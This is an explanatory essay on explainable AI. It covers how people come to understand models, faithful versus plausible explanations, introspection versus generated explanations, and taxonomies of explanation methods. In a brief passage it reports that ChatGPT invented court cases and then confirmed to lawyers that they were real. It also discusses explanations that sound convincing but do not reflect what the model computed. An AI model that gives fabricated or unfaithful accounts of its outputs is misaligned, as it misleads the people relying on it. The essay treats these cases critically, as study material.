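# Introspection and Generated Explanations: How People Come to Understand AI Models

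## What does it mean to understand a model?

Explainable AI is the study of how people can understand why an AI system gave a particular output, what it will do next, and when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers were already working on this in the 1980s with rule-based programs called expert systems. Interest returned when banks, courts and hospitals began using systems that learn from data, because nobody had written down the rules those systems follow.

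Much software needs no explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the examples of postal code sorting and ad servers, where either mistakes do little harm or long experience has shown that the system works. They argue that explanation is needed when people cannot fully specify what they want from a system. A bank can measure how often a loan model is right, but it will struggle to measure fairness, so somebody has to look at how the model decides. Some explanations come from examining the process that produced an output, while others are produced for a reader and may not reflect that process. Both are meant to help a person understand the model.

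### What a trained model is

A model is a program that turns an input into an output by arithmetic. A bank might use a very small one to decide on loans. The input is the applicant's income in thousands of dollars and the number of payments the applicant has missed. The model multiplies the income by 0.1, multiplies the missed payments by −2, and adds the results. An applicant with an income of 50 and one missed payment scores 5 − 2 = 3, and the model approves anyone who scores above zero. The multipliers, 0.1 and −2, are the model's weights. They were set by a training procedure, not a programmer. The procedure started from arbitrary values and went through thousands of past loans, adjusting each weight slightly to bring the output closer to the loan's actual outcome.

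Anyone can read this model. Missed payments count against the applicant, and each one cancels out 20 thousand dollars of income.

A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots and image classifiers, repeats the same operation in successive layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums in parallel, applies a simple function to each (such as replacing negative numbers with zero), and passes the resulting list of numbers to the next layer, which has its own weights. The list a layer computes for one input is called an activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations differ for every input. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes language models as taking in words, processing them as long lists of numbers, and producing words.

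Researchers can read all of those numbers, but reading them doesn't explain what the model does, partly because there are so many. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes. But ordinary programs can be enormous too, and programmers can still find the line responsible for what a program does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to. By contrast, he compares making a language model to growing a plant. Developers set the conditions, but no one designed the "vast matrices of billions of numbers" they find inside afterwards.

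Asking what each number is for doesn't help either. Researchers who studied image models found some neurons (a neuron is a single position in a layer's list) with a clear meaning, such as one that responded to cars. But Amodei reports that in language models the vast majority were an incoherent mix of unrelated words and concepts. This is called superposition. The network fits in more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron has a part in many concepts. Telling a loan applicant that neuron 4,012 has the value 0.83 therefore doesn't explain why the bank refused the loan, even if the statement is true.

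### Understanding as a set of abilities

A person can have every weight and activation of a network and still understand nothing about it, so many researchers define understanding by what a person can do. The abilities that matter most here are predicting the model's output on a new input, stating the rule it follows, and knowing where it fails. Someone who understands the bank's small model can work out that it will refuse an applicant with an income of 30 and two missed payments (3 − 4 = −1). They can also state the trade-off between income and missed payments, and identify people the model misclassifies, such as an applicant who missed three payments during a hospital stay and has paid on time ever since.

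Buschmeier and colleagues (2023) draw a similar but more general distinction in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*. They separate "enabledness", knowing how to do or decide something, from "comprehension", knowing that something is the case. They describe both as ranging from shallow to deep.

A person can have one of these abilities and lack another. Knowing the bank's rule by heart doesn't help someone spot its bad decisions, because that takes knowledge of borrowers. People can even predict a model's decisions without knowing its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that some people accurately predicted a simulated AI's decisions but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. The researchers therefore treat each ability as evidence of understanding, but none as the whole of it.

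Some philosophers object that abilities are only a consequence of understanding, since a person might understand something perfectly well but lack the words or practice to show it. That seems right about the concept, but a researcher who wants to compare two kinds of explanation needs something to measure. The easy alternative to testing abilities is to ask people how good an explanation is. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected such ratings and found no sign that they predicted how much an explanation helped.

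### Three things there are to understand

Even with abilities as the yardstick, "understanding the model" can mean different things. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, went through 32 papers that had measured people's understanding and sorted the measures by their target. They use the term decision boundary for the line that separates inputs with one answer from inputs with another. For an input X, the targets are:

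- **The task's decision boundary**, f(X), which gives the true answer. In the bank's case it separates applicants who will repay from applicants who won't.
- **The model's decision boundary**, g(X), which gives the model's answer. It separates the applicants whom the model approves from those whom it refuses.
- **The model's errors**, the inputs for which f(X) and g(X) differ.

A person's understanding is their own approximation of each of these, and researchers measure it by having the person make guesses and counting how many are right.

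Chen and colleagues then prove that, without assumptions about what people already know or suspect about the task (their "intuitions"), an explanation can improve understanding only of the model's decision boundary.

The argument starts from the fact that explanation methods compute an explanation from the model alone. If a person does not see the model's output, the explanation can help them guess it, provided they reason well, because both the explanation and the output depend on the model. Once they see the output, the only open question is whether it is right. The explanation cannot help answer that, because it came from the model, which contains no information about the correct answer in a new case beyond its own best estimate. A person with no intuitions about the task should therefore follow the output whether or not they have an explanation, so they cannot do better with the model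 than the model does alone.

Their example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic with a model's help. The alien gets a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input, here each word, by how much it contributed to the output. When the model files an article under sports, the word "basketball" gets a high score. The alien learns that the model associates this string of characters with the sports category, so it can predict the model's outputs better. But the word is still only a string of bits to the alien, so it doesn't know what belongs under sports and can't tell when the model is wrong.

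Unlike the alien, human readers bring relevant knowledge to an explanation. A judge who knows that race should play no part in predicting whether a defendant will reoffend can treat a high score for race as a warning. A judge who expects education to lower the risk can object to a model in which it raises the risk. Developers looking for bugs are in an even better position because they usually know the right answers, so whatever they learn about the model's boundary also shows them its errors. Sometimes an explanation adds to what people know. Chen and colleagues discuss a model that detects fake hotel reviews and gives weight to the word "Chicago". People who invent a hotel stay may name the city because they have no street or neighbourhood to mention, which would explain a weight that at first looks absurd.

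The theorems concern understanding of a single case and assume a reader who makes perfect use of the available information, so they set an upper limit on understanding and do not predict how real people will do. The 242-person experiment in the same paper bears on the role of intuitions and, by the paper's own account, does not test the theorems directly. The theorems also assume that the output is the best answer the model has, which looks doubtful for language models. Anthropic promotes its method for reading activations as a way to find things that a model's internals contain but its output leaves out. Where that happens, an explanation taken from the internals could alert even a reader with no intuitions to an error. A simpler way around the result is to put information about the truth into the explanation, for example by adding that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" weighs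 heavily.

### Testing understanding by prediction

In the most common tests, people try to simulate the model. In forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed it, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. But many explanations reveal the output. For example, if the scores for a loan application plainly add up to a refusal, the person has nothing left to predict. Hase and Bansal therefore let people study explanations of one set of examples and tested them on another.

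In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predict what the model will output for an altered version of the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a slightly different task, in which people say what must change in the input for the output to change. Hase and Bansal asked for predictions instead because they are easier to collect in large numbers than edits people have to invent.

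With language models, the altered input is often a new question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of a model asked whether a monkey would outlive a human being on average. The model answers no and explains, in part, that people live about 80 years on average. If the new question is whether the average person reaches 70, someone who has read the explanation can infer that the model will answer yes, and researchers can check whether it does. If the new question is how much a monkey weighs, the explanation doesn't imply an answer, so the question is not counted. The paper's score, simulation precision, is the share of the remaining questions on which the person's inference matches the model's answer.

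A score of this kind means little without a baseline. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a protocol in two phases: the predictor first works from the original input, the model's answer and the altered input, and then does the task again with the explanation added. Take an invented study with 100 altered loan applications. People predict 60 of the model's decisions correctly without an explanation and 75 with one. The gain is 15 percentage points, and only those 15 points are to the explanation's credit. A report that gave the 75% alone would hide the fact that guesswork and common sense had already supplied 60. (With two possible outputs, tossing a coin gets about 50.)

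People can also score well by ignoring the model. If the bank's model is right about 90 applicants in 100, a person who is good at judging borrowers can give their own answers and match it most of the time. Hase and Bansal guarded against this by balancing the cases the model got right with those it got wrong. They also required a prediction on every input, so that a method could not score well by applying to only a few easy cases. In Chen and colleagues' terms, both kinds of simulation measure understanding of the model's decision boundary. A gain of 15 points does not show whether anybody has become better at noticing the model's mistakes.

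### Faithful and plausible explanations

Simulation tests measure the reader's understanding, but researchers can also evaluate the explanation itself. Two properties of explanations are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what caused the model's output; some studies call it correctness or fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often failed to say which of the two they were measuring.

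Suppose that the bank replaces its small model with a large one that relies heavily on postcodes. A separate program, trained on letters by loan officers, writes a reason for each refusal. For one applicant, it writes that the cause was high existing debt. The applicant believes this, as any loan officer would, because it is what a loan officer would have written. But nothing in the program's training tied the reasons it writes to what the large model computes. The applicant pays off the debt and applies again from the same address, and the bank refuses again.

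Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator trained on human explanations as a case where plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome for a judge who consults a model about reoffending and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. An unconvincing explanation would at least put the judge on guard. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can also give a wrong answer with an explanation that accurately reflects how it got there. This is less harmful, because a reader then has some chance of seeing the flaw.

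It is hard to tell which kind of explanation one has. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to judge whether an explanation matches the model, because anyone able to do so would already understand the model. They also reject the idea that an explanation is faithful just because it helps people do better work. Their counterexample is a made-up system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users come to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, although none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its output.

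Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by experimenting on the model. With a feature attribution, for example, they can delete the highest-scoring words and see whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the scores are suspect. This test assumes that each word contributes independently of the others, which is often untrue of neural networks. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem, because every available test is a proxy with its own assumptions.

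A printout of every multiplication in the network would be perfectly faithful but too long to be useful, so a useful explanation has to leave things out. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research in philosophy and psychology, Miller (2018) finds that people who ask for an explanation want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that they expect one or two causes, rarely all of them. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input.

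Two years later, the same pair and other researchers proposed judging an explanation by the understanding it gives a person. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) count an explanation as successful if further cases don't contradict that understanding. They leave correctness out of their definition on the grounds that nobody can fully check it. They also warn that people fill the gaps in an explanation with assumptions about how a human would have thought. By this standard, the letter about high debt was successful until the second refusal. Most applicants see only their own decisions, but an auditor who sees thousands would have found the contradiction quickly.

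## How does introspection differ from a generated explanation?

Early expert systems built their explanations from the same rules that produced their advice, so their builders had little trouble with faithfulness. MYCIN, a 1970s program that helped doctors identify and treat infections, used if-then rules supplied by medical experts. Under one rule, if a rod-shaped bacterium meets two further laboratory conditions and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty of 0.8 (where 1 is definite).

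*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how MYCIN answered a doctor's questions about its reasoning. If MYCIN asked whether the infection was hospital-acquired and the doctor typed WHY, it printed the rule behind the question in English and showed which of the rule's conditions it had already established. A second WHY showed the larger goal, identifying the organism, and the rule that connected this goal to the organism's family. The doctor could type HOW to trace the reasoning in the other direction. For example, asking how MYCIN got the result of the staining test showed that it came from the doctor's own answer to question 11. MYCIN could answer these questions because it recorded every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, including the rules that failed.

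This is introspection because the information in the explanation came from the process that produced the output. Other programs of the time displayed "canned" text, which a programmer had written in advance and attached to parts of the code. If somebody later changed the code without updating the text, the program displayed a false explanation.

### Reciting a rule and justifying it

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) argues that a program does not explain itself well enough by reciting its steps. Swartout worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. The program could have answered some of them from its own code, such as how it calculated a target. But one user asked why it recommended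 temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The program could not have given that answer because its code did not contain the medical reason. The programmers needed that reason to write the code, but the program could run without it.

A literal account of the steps could even obscure the important information. When the program checked one patient's thyroid condition, it reported adding the condition to one list, removing it from another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The doctor needed to know that the program was going to lower the dose, but the lists were just bookkeeping and the 0.67 was the only hint of the change.

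Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, found the same gap when he tried to use its rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), he gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN's rules contained neither fact. Many doctors also could not say why the rules they followed were correct.

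Clancey also noticed that a justification can be useful without being true. Students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. This story still helped them, even though biologists had discredited it. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he called such justifications "post-hoc design rationales". They help people interpret why somebody wrote a rule, but they don't prove the rule correct.

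### Filter 2 and the red eyes

A neural network has no readable rules to show, so the choice between the two kinds of answer became starker. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) illustrated this with a system that names the species of a bird in a photograph. An introspection explanation, in their terms, describes how the model arrived at its output. It might say that the bird is a Western Grebe because "filter 2 has a high activation", where a filter is a set of weights that responds to a particular visual pattern. A justification explanation describes how the visible evidence fits the output, for example that the bird is a Western Grebe because "it has red eyes". They built a system that gives justification explanations because they expected these to be more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

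The researchers wanted each sentence to describe the bird in the photograph and to mention features that set its species apart. For example, a grebe and a Laysan albatross are both large birds with a white neck and a black back, but the grebe's red eye distinguishes it. The part of the system that writes the sentences learned from people's descriptions of birds, and it receives the classifier's image features and the species the classifier chose. But a sentence can meet both requirements by describing the bird, even if the classifier recognised the grebe by something else, such as the water around it.

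Miller takes a general definition of justification from Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017). By this definition, a justification explains why a decision is good but is not necessarily meant to describe how the decision was actually made. The red-eye sentence and the story about tetracycline and teeth both fit this definition.

Generated explanations also include accounts that don't justify the decision. Suppose the bank's software tries changes to a refused application until the model approves it, then displays a message to the applicant that a higher income would have been enough. The message leaves open whether the refusal was right, but it is still an account produced for a person by a procedure separate from the one that scored the application.

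Introspection differs from a generated explanation in where its information comes from, but information from the right source doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. A file of everything in the bank computer's memory would come from the right process, but it would be as useless to the applicant as a printout of every multiplication. A birdwatcher will easily understand the sentence about red eyes, but if the classifier relied on the water, the birdwatcher will wrongly expect it to fail when the eye is hidden and to succeed when the grebe is standing on grass.

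The sentence may still have taught the birdwatcher something true about grebes, which can be useful. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) used knowledge of the subject matter to write justifications for people without machine learning expertise. In their experiment, the justifications significantly helped people decide whether predictions were accurate. That supports the hunch about non-experts, but the participants could get better at checking predictions without knowing how the model reached them.

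### Inspection and self-report

A person has to look inside the bird classifier to find out that filter 2 was active, but people can ask a language model about itself. Researchers now use "introspection" for both, so the two need separate names. Inspection is people using tools to examine a model's weights, activations or gradients (a gradient measures how much the output would shift if a given number changed slightly). It produces real measurements, which people may misread. Self-report is a model's own statement about its internal states, mechanisms or tendencies. When a chatbot explains why it gave an answer, the user can read the explanation but doesn't know what produced it.

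*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a model's self-report as introspection only if its content is causally connected to the model's internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets stricter conditions. The report must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes, so a model that correctly calls itself a transformer (the usual design for language models) because it learned that phrase in training does not qualify. The state must also influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must have registered the state internally before putting it into words.

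The two papers disagree about whether a model introspects when it studies its own writing. The earlier one, *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discusses temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of words. A model can write a passage and infer from its style whether its temperature is high or low. The paper accepts this as a lightweight form of introspection because the setting influenced the report. It fails the stricter test because that influence passed through the written passage. The stricter test seems better for people trying to understand a model, since anybody could read the passage and draw the same conclusion, and they gain nothing by asking the model.

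Human self-reports have similar problems. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes how the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people in 1977 why they preferred one item to another and got plausible reasons that did not reflect how they had chosen. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses experiments in which misleading feedback distorted people's reports more when their internal evidence was weak, which suggests that people combine real evidence with guesswork. It also discusses the psychologists Ericsson and Simon's distinction between reporting information one attended to during a task and explaining a decision, which takes further inference. Similarly, a model might correctly report that it had registered an applicant's debt but be wrong that the debt led to the refusal.

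### Can an inaccurate explanation give understanding?

Philosophers call a state "factive" if it requires truth. Knowledge is factive, since nobody can know something false. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that understanding is not factive. A subway map misrepresents the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, and passengers understand the network better as a result. An engineer can use Newton's physics, which is strictly false, to work out why a bridge collapsed, and it would be odd to deny that the engineer understands the collapse.

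Páez applies this to neural networks because he thinks a true causal explanation of their decisions is impossible in principle. In his view, a network's numbers are too many and too interdependent for anyone to trace a decision back to particular paths, so he recommends simpler stand-in models that approximate the network. Anthropic's researchers have since traced parts of such paths, so he was probably too pessimistic.

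This supports the red-eye sentence less than one might expect. Just as a subway map has to show the right lines, stations and intersections, Páez wants stand-in models to be as faithful as possible, with their limitations fully disclosed. He also rejects purely functional understanding, which covers only how outputs vary with inputs, and compares it to trusting an oracle. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) sets a similar condition: an inaccurate explanation can give understanding if people stay aware of where and how it departs from the truth, which the birdwatcher is not told.

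Freiesleben and König (2023) take the opposing side in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, arguing that justifications are good reasons for a decision, while explanations are the actual reasons. The two sometimes coincide, but there is little reason to expect that when the "explainer" has seen only a single prediction from the model. They particularly object to highlighted images that suggest a model uses the parts a person would look at, because researchers then present the resemblance as a reason to trust the model. In their view, an explanation should help people decide whether or not to trust a model. They grant that humans often justify their actions instead of explaining them, but see no reason to accept the same from software.

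Miller notes that if the goal is to win a person's trust, a convincing but less likely explanation may work better than the true cause. The designer would then gain the person's trust without helping them understand the decision, which is why they asked.

Still, the two sides disagree less than it seems. Freiesleben and König accept that a simple explanation of a complex model cannot be faithful to every aspect of it, and they don't consider that an error. They object to explanations that give the wrong reasons. The subway map distorts distances, but these hardly matter to a passenger choosing where to change trains. The bank's letter about high debt is wrong about what the applicant should change, which is what the applicant needs to know. The map would also mislead someone planning to walk between stations, so whether an explanation is accurate enough depends on its use.

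According to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), when scientists explain a model in order to learn about nature, the explanations can support candidate hypotheses if there is outside corroboration, but cannot by themselves support claims about how the natural phenomenon works.

### Sarkar's "exoplanations"

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reasons language models give for their outputs are not explanations. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again, predicting one piece of text after another. A real explanation would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations involved in producing the original output. If the model cannot access that information while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it. Requesting the answer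 and the explanation together may improve the answer, but the explanation is still predicted text. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to explain. He considers even "justification" too generous a term, since it suggests that the model reflected on what it had done.

He illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were and that legal databases contained them.

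Sarkar sees uses for exoplanations. Someone who gets a spreadsheet formula from a chatbot needs to know what the formula does, and a description of the network's internals would only confuse them. He proposes that when a user asks a chatbot to explain itself, it should say that it can't and then offer arguments for and against its answer.

The "if" in this argument may not hold. In a transformer, the computation of each new word draws on activations from earlier positions in the text, so some information about how the model arrived at O may still be available when it writes E. Training can also help. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models' explanations of themselves kept up with changes in their behaviour that the training examples did not include. "Cannot" is therefore too strong, but the lawyers were still wrong to take a confident answer as evidence that ChatGPT had some way of checking.

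### Where the line blurs

Sarkar counts LIME and SHAP, two popular feature attribution methods, as explanations grounded in the model's mechanism, while Páez says LIME works without regard to the actual computation. Both are partly right. LIME repeatedly alters an input and records how the output changes, so its scores depend on the real model in a way that the bank's letter does not. But it never examines the computation between input and output, so its scores are generated explanations, although they have a much better claim to faithfulness than a story written to fit the output.

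Swartout's remedy for the digitalis program is a harder case. His system, XPLAIN, wrote the program automatically from stored medical facts and general principles, and recorded which ones led to each step. One principle was to give less of a drug to a patient whose condition makes it more dangerous. When a doctor asked why the program asked for a potassium level, it could answer that low potassium and digitalis can both lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. This answer justifies the step and also accurately explains why it is in the program, because XPLAIN used those medical reasons to write the code. Training a neural network produces weights but no such record.

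Tools that translate activations into sentences combine the two approaches in another way. The activations come from the process itself, but a second model writes the sentences. A reader cannot tell from the wording alone how much of a sentence comes from the activations and how much the second model added.

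## How are explanation methods categorised?

The split between introspection and generated explanations is one of many ways to sort explanation methods. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain or discuss such classifications. The papers broadly shared only the first three distinctions below, and some added the fourth.

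- **Transparent by design or post-hoc.** People can read the bank's small model directly, but they need a separate, post-hoc method to explain a large neural network.
- **Local or global.** "We refused you because of your two missed payments" covers one output, while "each missed payment cancels out 20 thousand dollars of income" covers the model's general behaviour.
- **Model-specific or model-agnostic.** TreeSHAP, a feature attribution method, works only on decision trees (models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions) because it uses their structure. LIME works on any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs.
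- **Form of output.** An explanation of a loan decision might consist of scores (+5 for income, −2 for missed payments), a rule, a similar past applicant, or a paragraph of text.

Methods don't always fit at one end of an axis. A loan officer could follow one applicant's path through a huge decision tree without understanding the whole tree, so the model would be readable locally but not globally. LIME's scores are usually local, but Zhong (2026) points out in *GFGE* that researchers can combine such scores across a dataset to study a model's general behaviour.

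Scores also differ in what they are assigned to. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of a model that checks a claim against evidence when both contain the name "Rodney". A score for each word can mark "Rodney" as important, but it can't show that the match between the claim and the evidence mattered. Researchers have to score pairs of words or phrases to show that.

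Developers accept opaque models because they usually expect them to be more accurate than transparent ones. Speith notes that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this, arguing that developers with enough time and expertise can solve most problems well enough with transparent models.

### What counts as transparent?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divided the field into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanations, which offer other useful information about it. Lipton then separated three properties that people call transparency:

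- **Simulatability:** a person can take the input and the weights and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. (Forward simulation doesn't require doing the model's arithmetic.)
- **Decomposability:** each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

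A model can have one of these properties and lack another. If the bank's model had ten thousand inputs, nobody could simulate it. If engineers had combined and transformed the inputs, the weights would no longer have an obvious meaning. Even a weight on a familiar input can mislead. In Lipton's example, vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk in a model of flu risk, depending on whether the inputs also include old age and weak immunity. Lipton therefore rejects the popular claim that linear models, which compute a weighted sum as the bank's does, are always easier to interpret than neural networks. A compact network may be more transparent than a very deep decision tree.

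*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three properties, and it limits the depth of ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Lipton sorted post-hoc methods into text, visualisations, local explanations and examples. These categories overlap. For example, the sentence about the grebe's red eye is both a text explanation and a local one. Lipton also admitted that the broader division between transparency and post-hoc explanation isn't absolute, because some post-hoc methods are meant to show what a model's parameters do.

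By this classification, human explanations of human decisions are post-hoc, since nobody can simulate or decompose a brain. Lipton took this as a reason for caution. College admissions officers have attributed their decisions to applicants' "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason was racial or gender discrimination, and developers who tune explanations to satisfy people could end up with software whose explanations mislead in the same way.

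### What the explanation is about

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) divide methods for explaining neural networks into three groups. The first explains processing, meaning why a particular input leads to a particular output, which the researchers compare to following a program's steps as it runs. The second explains representation, meaning what information the network contains, which they compare to examining a program's data structures. The third consists of explanation-producing systems, which engineers design from the outset to be easier to explain.

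ResNet, a well-known image classifier, shows why researchers might study representation as well as processing. It has about 50 million weights and performs about 10 billion operations on each image. Nobody can follow all of these, so researchers explain its processing by building a simpler stand-in model or marking the parts of the image that most influenced the output. But ResNet has only about 100 layers, and researchers can study representation by investigating what a layer, a neuron or a combination of neurons responds to. With the bird classifier, a heatmap of the photograph would explain processing, and a finding that filter 2 responds to red circles would explain representation. The sentence about red eyes comes from an explanation-producing system.

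That last group fits awkwardly with the others because it describes how engineers built a system rather than what they want to explain. Gilpin and colleagues say that the design may make processing, representations or something else easier to understand. The groups also don't separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. A stand-in model counts as an explanation of processing even though it only imitates the network.

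Knowing which group a method belongs to helps researchers choose a test for it. They can check a stand-in model by comparing its outputs with the network's. For a claim about representation, they can use networks whose behaviour they already know. Gilpin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers wrote a class name on each training image and trained several versions of a network, varying how often the name was wrong. They could then check whether their method found a strong "text" concept only in the versions that relied on the writing. Explanation-producing systems are harder to test. If one gives an odd explanation for how it classified a bird, it may have classified the bird for an odd reason, or it may have described a sensible classification badly.

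### Source, depth and scope

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026; first appeared in 2018) comes closest to the distinction between introspection and generated explanations. Sheh and Monteath placed explanations on three dimensions so that people who specify or buy an AI system could state what kind of explanation they need.

**Source** is where an explanation's information comes from. Introspective explanations draw on the process that produced the decision, while post-hoc rationalisations come from another system or from observing the model from the outside. Sheh and Monteath treat these as ends of a continuum. They also require that people be able to interpret introspective information, which rules out a printout of every weight.

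Explaining a decision has been compared to drawing a curve through a single point, because infinitely many curves fit. A post-hoc rationalisation may match every decision so far and fail on the next one, and people can find out where it fails only by trying more cases.

An explanation's **depth** is either attribute or model. An attribute explanation describes how the model used the features of the input. Attribute identity names the features that mattered ("missed payments"), while attribute use shows how they mattered, including where the decision boundary lies ("each missed payment cancels out 20 thousand dollars of income"). A model explanation also covers how the training data and background knowledge produced the model, for example by showing that the bank trained it on loans from a recession. Sheh and Monteath find that researchers largely neglect model explanations. They imagine a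 military robot that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Its operators would want to know what in the image misled it and what in its training was responsible, since the training might show where it will make the same mistake again.

**Scope** is either justification, which concerns a specific decision or group of decisions, or teaching, which concerns anything more general, such as the differences between two species. This is an unusual use of "justification". Hendricks and colleagues used the word for a sentence that may not reflect how the model decided, but in Sheh and Monteath's scheme a justification explanation can be completely faithful. The labels are easy to confuse, and Sheh and Monteath swap "depth" and "scope" in a passage about legal compliance.

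Two options on each dimension make eight combinations, and Sheh and Monteath think decision trees can provide explanations of all eight kinds. They warn, however, that if the true boundary between two classes is, for example, the diagonal line y = x, a tree that tests x and y separately can only approximate it with a staircase of rules. A long enough staircase is as uninformative to a person as the weights of a neural network.

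Some combinations are possible even though they seem contradictory. For example, a robot that took the long way around a building might explain, "Because Fred told me to go that way last week." This explanation has model depth because it refers to what the robot learned earlier, but it can still be a post-hoc rationalisation.

### Four explanations of one grebe

Suppose that a classifier has labelled a photograph as a Western Grebe, and its developers have four explanations of that output.

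The first statement is that filter 2 has a high activation. Its source is "introspective", provided that somebody knows what filter 2 responds to, because the information comes from the classifier's own computation. Its depth is "attribute identity" because it names something the classifier detected but doesn't show how that affected the choice of species. Its scope is "justification" because it covers one photograph.

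A heatmap of the photograph has the same depth and scope, but its source depends on how the developers made it. If they covered one patch of the photograph at a time and recorded how the output changed, they used only the classifier's inputs and outputs. If they calculated gradients, they also used its internals.

The sentence about red eyes is harder to categorise. *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017) describes the bird system's sentences as post-hoc rationalisations. Sheh and Monteath mention the same system among methods that use information from inside a network. They call some of these methods partly introspective, because the explanation and the decision may share intermediate steps.

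Both descriptions are partly right, because the program that writes the sentence uses the species name as well as the classifier's image features. Hendricks and colleagues point out that the name can keep the program from mistaking a red eye for a red eyebrow, because "red eye" is more likely for that species. This makes the sentence more accurate about grebes, but part of it then comes from what people usually write about grebes, not from what the classifier found in this photograph. Like the heatmap, the sentence has attribute identity as its depth and justification as its scope.

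Finally, the developers could show the training images that the classifier treats as most similar. One way to find them, which Lipton describes, is to compare the network's activations for the new photograph with those for other images. This makes the source partly introspective, although Lipton lists the method under post-hoc explanations. Sheh and Monteath count similar cases as teaching because these show what the model treats as alike. The depth is unclear because the images come from the training set but aren't necessarily the ones that shaped the relevant weights. The images also come without a named attribute, so viewers have to guess what the birds have in common, which might be the water.

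### Why classifications conflict

Speith counted six papers with a taxonomy of explanation methods in 2021 alone, and found that such taxonomies are built in four ways. Some researchers sort methods by how they extract information, for example by altering inputs or using gradients. Others sort them by result, such as feature scores, a simpler stand-in model or examples. Others classify each method along several independent dimensions, such as whether it is local or global. The fourth approach mixes these criteria, so "visual explanation" and "local explanation" appear side by side as if they were alternatives.

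As a result, papers put the same method in different categories. LIME fits a simple model to the large model's behaviour around one input and reports the simple model's weights as scores. Various papers list it under surrogate models (stand-ins for the large model), feature importance and "explanation by simplification", which is another name for surrogate models. Counterfactual explanations appear under local explanations in one paper and under examples in another. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are both attribution methods for neural networks. One paper classes Integrated Gradients as altering inputs and DeepLIFT as using the network's structure, while another does the reverse. Both methods compare the real input with a reference input and use the network's internals, so each label describes only part of what they do.

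Most of these conflicts arise because researchers treat categories as exclusive when the categories describe different aspects of a method. Speith first proposes a combined taxonomy in which functioning, result and output format are separate dimensions, and a method can have several values on one dimension. He also proposes a searchable database of classified methods and a series of questions to guide people to a suitable method, starting with whether the AI system already exists.

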